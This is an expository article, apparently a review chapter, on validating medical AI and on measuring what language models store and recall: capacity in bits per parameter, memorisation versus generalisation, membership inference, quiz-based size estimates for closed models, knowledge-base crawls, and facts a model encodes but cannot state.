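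The X-ray research partly supports him. Researchers have studied the insides of these models for years without settling whether they use race, but a simple comparison of error rates showed that one model missed more effusions in Black patients. Glocker and colleagues themselves say that no method of inspecting a model can replace well-designed validation studies.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that an accurate diagnosis does not guarantee a healthier patient. Doctors have to act on the output, and they may ignore or misread a system they don't understand, so a less accurate system that they do understand could do more good. Hatherley and colleagues also question whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy scores, but London could answer that researchers should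 measure patients' health as well. It is also unclear whether explanations would help doctors. Hatherley and colleagues doubt the value of methods that explain a model's output after the fact, because these only approximate what the model does. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* counters that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together.

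London discusses a case in which an accurate model could have been dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than the alternatives did. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true of the patients in its data, because doctors had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. Testing the predictions against old records would not have revealed the problem, although a trial in which the model guided treatment might have, by harming patients.

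Results from one hospital may also fail to hold at another. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026), which concerns X-ray tools for detecting lung disease in former miners in southern Africa, warns that accuracy predictably falls when patients differ from those in the training data. Yang and colleagues found that fairness is even less dependable. They compared the Boston models' results on X-rays from Boston and from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute. Models with a higher AUC in Boston consistently had a higher AUC elsewhere, but in five of the 16 combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In a separate example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly reported "no finding" about equally often for women and men there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

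The same study offers the best evidence that knowing what a model encodes can be useful. Yang and colleagues asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model that will be fair at others. On average, choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' demographics worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gaps at the original hospital. Probing the models gave information that the original hospital's test results did not, though it could not show what any single model used. The evidence is mostly about age and sex. Only one of the five outside collections recorded race, so at most 8 of the 42 comparisons involved it.

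London's argument can still hold if "proven" means proven on the hospital's own patients, for each group separately. In 2024, according to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical AI models on outside data. A hospital testing a model itself needs many patients. Lotfinia and colleagues had 11,179 in their Boston test set, but they typically still couldn't tell a racial difference in AUC from chance unless it exceeded about 0.08. A hospital with a few hundred Black patients could easily miss a real difference.

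## Measuring a model's storage capacity in bits

A probe looks for one piece of information at a time, such as a patient's race. Researchers have also tried to measure a model's capacity, which is the total amount of information its weights can store, in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of eight takes three such questions, or three bits. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048.

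### How prediction saves bits

Nobody can count the bits in the weights directly, but a language model's predictions offer an indirect measure. Suppose someone wants to send a text to a friend who has a copy of the same model. Both copies compute the same probabilities for the next token, so the sender can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. With a standard technique called arithmetic coding, the message comes out almost exactly this long:

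code length in bits = −log₂(probability the model gives the text)

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2 after "The Eiffel Tower is in", encoding the word takes one bit. At a probability of 1/1,024, it takes ten bits. The code length of a text is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens, so a model that predicts a text well can compress it.

A sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes an average of 64 × 11 = 704 bits to encode if the model has no information about it. If a model that trained on the sequence encodes it in 104 bits, its weights have stored the other 600. At a typical step, that model gives the correct token a probability of about 32%, up from 1 in 2,048. Random tokens follow no pattern, so grammar and general knowledge can't have helped. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used such sequences and also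 tested their models on 1,024 random sequences that the models had not trained on. The models shortened the encoding of each by less than a quarter of a bit.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

With ordinary text, a short code length is ambiguous. A model may predict a sentence well because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore divide what a model has learned into two parts. *Unintended memorisation* is information about the particular dataset. *Generalisation* is information about the process that produced the data, such as the regularities of English. They separate the two with a reference model, whose code length serves as an estimate of how far general knowledge alone can compress the text:

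unintended memorisation = code length under the reference model − code length under the trained model

Suppose a newspaper paragraph about a divorce has 100 tokens and would take 1,100 bits to encode without a model. The reference model encodes it in 300 bits and the trained model in 220. Of the 880 bits the trained model saves, 800 count as generalisation and 80 as memorisation of that paragraph. If the trained model uses more bits than the reference model, memorisation counts as zero.

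The answer depends on the reference model. If the reference has also trained on the paragraph, it will encode the paragraph in few bits too, and the 80 bits will shrink. If it is bad at legal language, some ordinary legal vocabulary will count as memorised. Any decent reference model has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so that counts as generalisation under this definition, although most people would call it a stored fact.

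### The plateau at 3.6 bits

Random sequences remove the need for a reference model, because the best possible code length without memorisation is known exactly. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models from scratch on increasingly large sets of 64-token random sequences. The total number of bits stored grew with the data and then levelled off, and they took that maximum as the model's capacity. It was close to 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store about 3.6 million bits, enough for about 5,100 complete sequences. Training it on 20,000 sequences doesn't increase that total.

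Each parameter takes up much more than 3.6 bits of computer memory. When Morris and colleagues doubled the training precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or 9%, so training makes little use of the extra bits.

They then turned to ordinary text, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. As the training data grew, the models memorised until their capacity was full. After that, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. But Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a model with room to spare doesn't always memorise first. They trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. Some networks had more than enough estimated capacity to memorise every training example, yet they got new examples right as soon as they got the training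 examples right. Spare capacity therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised anything. Song and Ye argue that the outcome depends partly on whether the network learns the rule or the list of answers faster.

### Facts about invented people

A buyer would rather know how many facts a model can store than how many random tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts with biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random, then wrote them up in varied English sentences. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date carried about 16 bits of information, and all six details together carried 47.6.

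Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the bits needed to encode the names and facts, so how well a model predicts a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" doesn't affect their result. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After some extra training on questions about other people, the models could also recall most of these facts when asked.

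Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when the models saw each fact only 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, in this case biographies of 100 million other invented people, few of whom appeared more than once, the models stored up to 20 times less about the people who appeared 100 times. Adding a marker to the start of each useful biography, comparable to the name of a reliable website, cut the loss to a factor of two, even though nobody told the models what the marker meant. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce how much the models stored from the useful biographies.

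Allen-Zhu and Li calculate from the 2-bit figure that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in the 20.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They extrapolate the model's capacity from measurements on smaller models, and their estimate of the knowledge in the text is a guess. Even if they are right, a fact that appears in only one textbook gets far fewer than the 1,000 exposures behind the 2-bit figure.

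### Why other studies get other numbers

Several studies from 2026 give further constants. Song and Ye had their networks memorise random labels for short equations. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random strings of zeros and ones. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". Tan and colleagues measured the capacity of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model and often share as separate files.

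| Study | What the model had to store | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Every bit saved | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, in an adapter | Every bit saved | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | Names and facts | 2 to 2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, up to 40,000 exposures | Final item of each fact | 2.0 to 2.2 |
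| Song and Ye | Random labels | Labels | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Zeros and ones, at unequal rates | Strings at least 90% correct | 0.5 to 1 |

Part of the spread comes from how each study counts bits. Song and Ye count only the labels, at about 7 bits each, although the network also has to tell thousands of equations apart. Nguyen and colleagues count a string only if the model predicts at least 90% of it, so half-stored strings add nothing to the total. Their strings also varied widely in frequency. Their settings imply that the most common string appeared about 4 million times during the deeper models' training, and the rarest about 40 times.

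The amount a model stores also depends on how long it is trained. When Tan and colleagues retrained all the weights of a small model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The latter is close to Morris and colleagues' 3.83. The location of the trainable weights matters too. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when it adjusted the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, while one of about the same size stored 2.03 when it adjusted the attention layers, which move information between positions.

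Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on a model with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The random model's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When they added a single trainable number that scaled the outputs up, the figure rose to 3.23. Without that change, the low figure could have been mistaken for evidence that an adapter needs a properly trained model underneath. A measured capacity is therefore the most that was stored with one training procedure, and a better procedure may store more.

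Basareh and colleagues make the bolder claim that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and that earlier studies trained too briefly to see this. But their claim leaves out the embedding table, which holds one such list for every token in the vocabulary and made up 99% of the parameters in their largest experiment. The facts in that experiment carried about 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits for each of the 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. No parameter can hold that much, so the embedding table must have held most of the information. When every parameter is included, their result matches the usual number of bits per parameter, shown in the table above.

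### Eight billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues apply their constant to a model with 8 billion parameters that has trained on 15 trillion tokens:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 GB

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

On average, a model can store about 2 bits from a 1,000-token article in its weights, compared with 47.6 bits for the details of one invented person.

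This calculation applies the constant to a model more than 1,000 times larger than the largest in the random-sequence table, which has 6.86 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's 2-bit figure is supported by experiments on models with up to 500 million parameters, but such experiments take a lot of computing. One of their runs, on data about 10 million invented people, took 64 graphics processors eight and a half days. The main conclusion doesn't need an exact constant. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, the weights cannot hold more than 16 GB, however well the model trains. That is still under 0.01 bits per training token, so the model cannot have stored more than a tiny part of its training data word for word.

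*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses the same relation in reverse to estimate a closed model's size from the facts it recalls.

### Telling whether a text was in the training data

The small average also bears on membership inference, or telling whether a given text was in a model's training data. In the usual method, if a model encodes a text in fewer bits than expected for a text of that sort, it probably trained on it. Morris and colleagues trained models on datasets of different sizes and found that the method worked less well as the data outgrew the model's capacity. They fitted a formula to these results and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that the method will do no better than guessing on the average text for today's large models, which train on far more data than they can store.

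A novelist who runs such a test on her book and finds nothing therefore learns very little about whether the book was in the training data. But the prediction is only about averages. Morris and colleagues found that the texts their models had memorised most were those with rare words or in foreign languages. OpenAI likewise got exact details out of large commercial models by questioning them about SWE-bench Verified.

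### Which texts take up the space

Two bits per article is an average. Most articles leave almost nothing in the model, but a few may leave a great deal. If a novel has 130,000 tokens and a reference model needs 3 bits for each, storing the whole book takes 390,000 bits, or about 49 kilobytes, and 3.6 GB has room for more than 70,000 such books. The ceiling therefore doesn't rule out that the model has stored a particular novel, and its author would have to test whether the model can reproduce it word for word.

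A limit on how much a file can store gives more protection when the file is small. The largest adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on their small model had 197,000 parameters and stored up to 3.4 bits per parameter, or about 84 kilobytes in total. A hospital that trains such an adapter on patient records and then shares it can be fairly sure it doesn't contain all the records. But 84 kilobytes would still hold the details of about 14,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people.

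How the hospital trains the adapter may matter more than how much the adapter can hold. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data for a task and trained the same adapter on that data in two ways. When it trained on written answers that contained the secrets, it stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets. When it trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own good answers, it stored none of those bits. The model rarely or never produced a secret, so the training had nothing to reward.

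Nguyen and colleagues found that their models got better at memorising with practice. Partway through training, they replaced all the random strings with new ones, and the models learned the new strings faster than they had learned the old ones. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new 100-bit strings after seeing them once. This is a reason for a person whose divorce appeared once in a local paper not to rely on rarity for protection, although rarity does give some, given how much Allen-Zhu and Li's models depended on repetition.

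## Estimating what a closed model knows from its answers

Capacity figures put a limit on how much a model can store, but they don't show which facts it has stored. Outsiders can only find that out for a closed model by asking it questions. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 questions and estimated their size from the results. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked a model for facts about one man, then for facts about everything named in the answer, and repeated this until they had 101 million statements. Li's method samples what a model knows, while the second produces something closer to a full list.

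### Questions a model cannot reason out

Bojie Li is the chief scientist of Pine AI, a start-up that makes an AI assistant. For three years he and a few colleagues had asked each new model about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at his university in China. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. The quiz applies the same idea more systematically. (The "probes" in its title are quiz questions, not classifiers that read activations.)

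Each parameter stores only a few bits, so the more rare facts a model recalls, the more parameters it must have at minimum. This holds only if the model had to store the answers rather than work them out, so Li excluded questions that a rule or arithmetic would answer, such as the systematic names of chemical elements. Founding years work well. A model may be able to guess that a museum opened between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year out of roughly 500 still takes about nine bits.

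Li first had GPT-5 write questions at different levels of difficulty. About 82% of them fell in the two easiest of his seven tiers, whatever level he had asked for. A language model can't write a reliable question about a fact it has never learned, so he took most of the harder ones from outside sources. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, supplied 557, many of them about the year a university, bridge or sports club began. Another 345 came from research records. Each of these questions named a computer scientist and asked for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A correct field alone earned half a point, which limited the reward for guessing.

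Six models of increasing strength set the tiers, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into tier 3, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six models got wrong. Another Gemini model graded the answers, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

### From a score to a size

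Li gave the quiz to 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameter counts. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. He then fitted a straight line:

score in percentage points = 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + constant

A model with ten times as many parameters tends to score about 16 points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). To test it, he left out one model at a time, refitted the line and used it to estimate the missing model's size. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, but the estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia was about 490 billion. For a closed model, he gives a range from about a third of the estimate to about three times it, which should contain the true size 90% of the time. He estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1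 trillion.

Five extra points double the estimated size of a model, so small errors in the score cause large errors in the estimate. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li deducted a point for each wrong answer and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran his code in a LessWrong forum post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and found two main problems. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on hard tiers could fall below zero, but the code raised those scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. With the small models' scores raised, the fitted line matched GPT-5.5's score to an enormous model. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either.

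Li replied under the post that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, that nobody had reviewed them, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The 4.7 trillion figure comes from his revision, which dropped the penalty and 89 faulty questions. The paper is still a preprint by a single author at a company. Since OpenAI has not published GPT-5.5's size, nobody outside OpenAI can say which of the three estimates is closest.

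The comparison between open-weight models is more reliable because it doesn't require guessing their sizes. Among 100 of these models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that newer ones scored hardly any better on the quiz than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, which could easily be chance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the quiz analysis, adjusting for differences between developers and between model families, and the result held. A small new model may therefore reason as well as a large old one while recalling far fewer obscure facts, so a buyer who needs those facts should test for them separately.

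Recall is also uneven within a single subject. On questions about the best-known entities from Wikidata, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Li suggests this is because every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but few say when it opened. Similarly, a model could describe a common drug fluently and still fail to recall one of its rarer interactions.

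### Refusals and guesses

Under the revised marking, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the tier 5 questions, and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Li thinks refusals probably explain most of the gap in scores, which taken literally would mean that Sonnet 4 has less than a twentieth as many parameters as its predecessor. He concedes that the answers alone can't show whether Sonnet 4 still has the facts, and he treats the scores of models that often refuse as lower bounds.

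A model's score can shift a lot even when its weights don't change. When DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote out its reasoning before answering, its score rose by 17.3 points, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12. The same change lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 11 points, apparently because it refused more often. The quiz therefore measures what a model will state under one set-up, and may miss some of what it has learned.

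Guessing can raise scores. The strongest models score 22% to 28% on tier 7, which Li attributes partly to luck. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but there is no principled way to set its size, and changing it shifts the size estimates by a factor of two or three. Models also differ greatly in how readily they guess. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer a question from the three hardest tiers correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining at least 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 also supplied the statements for a second census.

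### Following the names

A quiz can't turn up a subject that its author never thought of. Hu and colleagues let the model's own answers decide what to ask next:

1. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 described something like hyperlinks. It returned statements in three parts, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT".
2. The model then picked out the answers that were names of particular things. "MIT" counted, but a date did not.
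3. Each new name became the subject of another request. The crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
4. Afterwards, software merged relations that meant the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and removed some duplicate people.

The team stopped after ten rounds, when the run had taken 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trials. The resulting collection, called GPTKB (KB stands for "knowledge base"), has statements about 2.9 million entities. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second collection, which contains 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 and cost $14,000. Price is one reason so few such collections exist. In 2024, the team estimated that a run on GPT-4o, then a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, would cost about $825,000.

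The first crawl found thousands of statements about people's hobbies and styles of art, which Wikidata had no standard way to record. A crawl also lets researchers count things that the model can't count itself. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT gave no useful answer when asked how many people it knew of, whereas the GPT-4.1 collection lists 1.2 million.

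Such counts can mislead, though. ChatGPT said that it probably knew more men than women, and Ghosh and colleagues mark this as false because the collection labels 1.16 people female for every one it labels male. But only about 22% of the people in the collection have a gender label. The earlier GPT-4o-mini collection had 15,000 female labels and 8,000 male ones, yet male first names were more common than female ones, by 47% to 37%. The models may mention gender more often when the person is a woman.

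### How invented facts get in

To check accuracy, Hu and colleagues took 1,000 statements from the first collection, searched the web for each and had a Llama model judge whether the results supported it. The model rated 31% true, 8% implausible or false, and the other 61% plausible, meaning the results neither confirmed nor refuted them. Ghosh and colleagues used the same judge on the GPT-4.1 collection, and it rated 75% true. They contrast this with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and conclude that benchmarks overstate how accurate the model's knowledge is. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because MMLU supplies possible answers and web searches often fail to confirm obscure truths. Still, a crawl reaches obscure subjects that an exam would leave out.

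An invented answer affects at most one question in a quiz, but in a crawl the model can then be asked about what it invented. GPT-4o-mini came up with fictional characters called "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", and could then supply facts about them. It returned nothing for about half of the 5.8 million names it received, which filtered out some of the invented ones. But in a sample of 1,000 of the remaining entities, the judge could verify 74% on the web, found 9% plausible and could not verify 17%.

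Most errors were more ordinary. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 statements from the GPT-4.1 collection that they could not confirm. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the detail was wrong. One listed William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of a congressional district in Ohio. Another nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The remaining nine had garbled relations, probably because the researchers' software had merged relations that meant different things. Errors that the software introduced into GPTKB are not evidence of what the model knows.

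The number of statements also depends on the method. In the first collection, 860,000 entities had exactly ten statements and 66,000 had exactly fifty, and the prompt used both numbers as examples of how many facts to give. Hu and colleagues say their method gives a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. That is reasonable if only true statements are counted, but not for the total of 101 million, which includes invented and duplicate statements. The latest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), works out which names refer to the same entity during the crawl, and has 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities.

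### Whether the crawl ends and repeats

Neither of the first two large crawls finished, so neither can be called a complete census. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tried smaller crawls, each limited to ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* or an index of German shares. All 30 runs that used GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts finished. A Babylon run took about three hours and found about 1,670 named entities.

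The Italian, German and French runs on Babylon were still going after 96 hours, when the researchers stopped them. The Italian run kept producing longer versions of names it already had, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Of five other models, only two finished. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million statements, mostly invented, and had moved off topic to Iraq's central bank, which opened in 1947. Another model, Teuken, kept adding "mu" to the end of a king's name, and each longer name counted as a new entity. One such subject would be enough to keep a general crawl going forever, so the crawl's size when researchers stop it doesn't measure how much the model knows.

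Giordano and Razniewski also repeated the Babylon crawl ten times with identical settings. The runs were similar in size but not in content. They measured the overlap between the lists of entities from two runs, A and B, as

overlap = number of entities in both A and B / number in A or B or both

The average overlap was 0.33, which for two lists of equal length means that about half the names on one also appear on the other. Differences in wording seem to explain the smaller part of the mismatch, although they conclude that the knowledge is consistent and that the model words it differently each time. Of 1,060 entities that appeared in the first run but not in the second, only 152 had a close match in meaning there. More often, the second run had missed a link. If no answer mentions the person or place that would have led to a certain king, the crawl never reaches the king. The overlap depended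 little on the starting entity and more on popularity. It was 0.51 for the best-known quarter of the entities in Wikidata and 0.22 for entities not in Wikidata.

One remedy is to run the crawl several times and keep only the statements that recur. Giordano and Razniewski kept those that appeared in at least three of ten runs, which should remove many one-off inventions. But the rule also removes facts that the model rarely states. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same seven statements about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight, so the rule removes all seven.

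### What a missing answer shows

Anyone who had run only one of those eight crawls might have concluded that the model had learned nothing about the Celestial Bull. Asking directly doesn't always reveal what a model has learned either. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages for which GPT-4.1 had named B as A's spouse but not A as B's, then asked it who B's spouse was. It gave the right name 9% of the time, no name 13% of the time and a wrong name the rest of the time.

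How much a missing answer shows depends on how likely the model was to answer if it had the fact. Let p be the probability, before asking, that the model encodes the fact, and q the probability that it states the fact in one attempt if it does. Ignoring lucky guesses,

P(encoded, given no answer) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

If p is 50% and q is about 0.2, as it was for the Celestial Bull, one run that omits the subject lowers the probability only to 44%. Ten such runs would lower it to about 10% if the runs were independent. Ten statements about Ereshkigal, the queen of the underworld, appeared in seven of the ten runs. With q at 0.7, a single omission lowers the probability to 23%. A missing answer is therefore better evidence about well-known subjects than about obscure ones.

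The same reasoning applies to private information. Ghosh and colleagues searched the GPT-4.1 collection for sensitive details and found two phone numbers, one email address and no home addresses. They describe the model's knowledge as "well-filtered", but add that this is no formal guarantee of privacy. A crawl includes questions about a person only if an earlier answer has named him, so it would probably never reach the man whose divorce was in the local paper. He could ask the model about himself, but if it declines every question about private individuals, q is zero and the probability stays at 50% however many times he asks.

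## Facts a model has stored but cannot state

Suppose someone asks a language model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The correct answer is Oasis, but the model names another band. The model may never have stored the fact, because the fact was rare in its training data or the model has too few parameters. Or its weights may contain the fact, but the question didn't bring it out. In that case, the same model might answer correctly if asked where Oasis played their first gig. An accuracy score counts both failures as wrong answers, although they call for different remedies. More training data or a larger model might supply a missing fact, whereas a model that has already stored the fact needs a better question or training that improves recall.

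*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to tell these failures apart in 13 models by varying how questions were asked. It used this method because nine of the models were closed, so the researchers couldn't look for facts in their activations.

### Ten questions about each fact

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things in the order the article mentions them. For example, one article names the band Love and Money and then its bassist, Bobby Paterson. A *direct* question asks for whatever comes later in the text, in this case the bassist. A *reverse* question gives Paterson's name and asks for the band.

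Software built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each fact and used web searches to discard facts whose questions had more than one possible answer. Every model answered each question eight times directly and eight times with *thinking*, which means that it wrote out intermediate reasoning before the answer. That produced about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked them, and each question received a grade:

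g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Refusals and partly correct answers don't count either way, so a question with three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four refusals gets 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 on *at least one* of two questions that include the original text

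known: g(q) > 0.5 on *all* of four questions that do not

To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the article up to the point just before the answer. The model then either continued the text or answered a direct question about what came next. It had probably trained on this article, so the text gave it a very good chance of producing the fact. The researchers switched thinking off for this test, because a model that reasons might work out an answer it hasn't stored. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked a direct and a reverse question without the article, each in two wordings. "Known" here therefore means reliably recalled. The last four of the ten questions were multiple-choice versions of these four.

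Together, the two definitions sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each for four models. Gemma 3 is a family of open-weight models from Google, and the sizes are in parameters.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
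| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95% and 98% of the facts, respectively. When answering without a thinking step, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and the figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 26%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, is now the main limit on such models.

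Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because passing one question out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the article, it would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. It would appear to have stored nearly everything and lost access to a third of it, even though the article made no difference. The article may also contain clues to the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess.

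Comparing popular and obscure facts avoids this problem, because the same standard applies to both. Obscurity affected Gemini 3 Pro's recall much more than its storage. The model encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

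The paper's claim that larger models store more facts without necessarily recalling them better is less convincing. Of the facts they had encoded, the smallest Gemma model recalled about 6% directly and the largest about 47%. The paper bases its claim on recall failures becoming more common as the Gemma models increased in size, but a model that has encoded very little has few facts it can fail to recall.

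### Asking in reverse

The question about the Boardwalk club goes in the harder direction, from the later item back to the earlier one. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, a weakness that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. It may be why GPT-4.1 could name one partner in a marriage as the other's spouse but usually not the other way round.

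GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when Calderon and colleagues asked directly and 74% when they asked in reverse. But when the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

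The multiple-choice version of the reverse question asks which of four bands Bobby Paterson helped to form, and one of the options is Love and Money. A correct answer shows that the model has stored some connection between the two that it can use when it is given the band's name, which a tester who asked only the open question would have missed. But the model may have stored only a link from the band to its bassist, which is enough to pick the band from the list, and no link from the bassist to the band.

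### Answers that rank first and never appear

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for stored facts that the model doesn't output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of three open-weight models with what a probe can read from their activations. The models were versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The roughly 1,700 questions were about whom a person had married, who wrote a book, which label represented a musician and which company made a product.

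A single answer depends partly on luck, so the researchers defined knowledge by how well a model ranks all the plausible answers. For each question,

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

K is 1 when every correct answer, however it is worded, scores above every incorrect one. It is much like AUC, but it covers the answers to a single question and gives no credit for ties. Its value depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues took three scores from the model's outputs: the probability that it would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would call the answer correct. For a fourth score, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the test answers.

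One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2, leaving out the one adjusted for length:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
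| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

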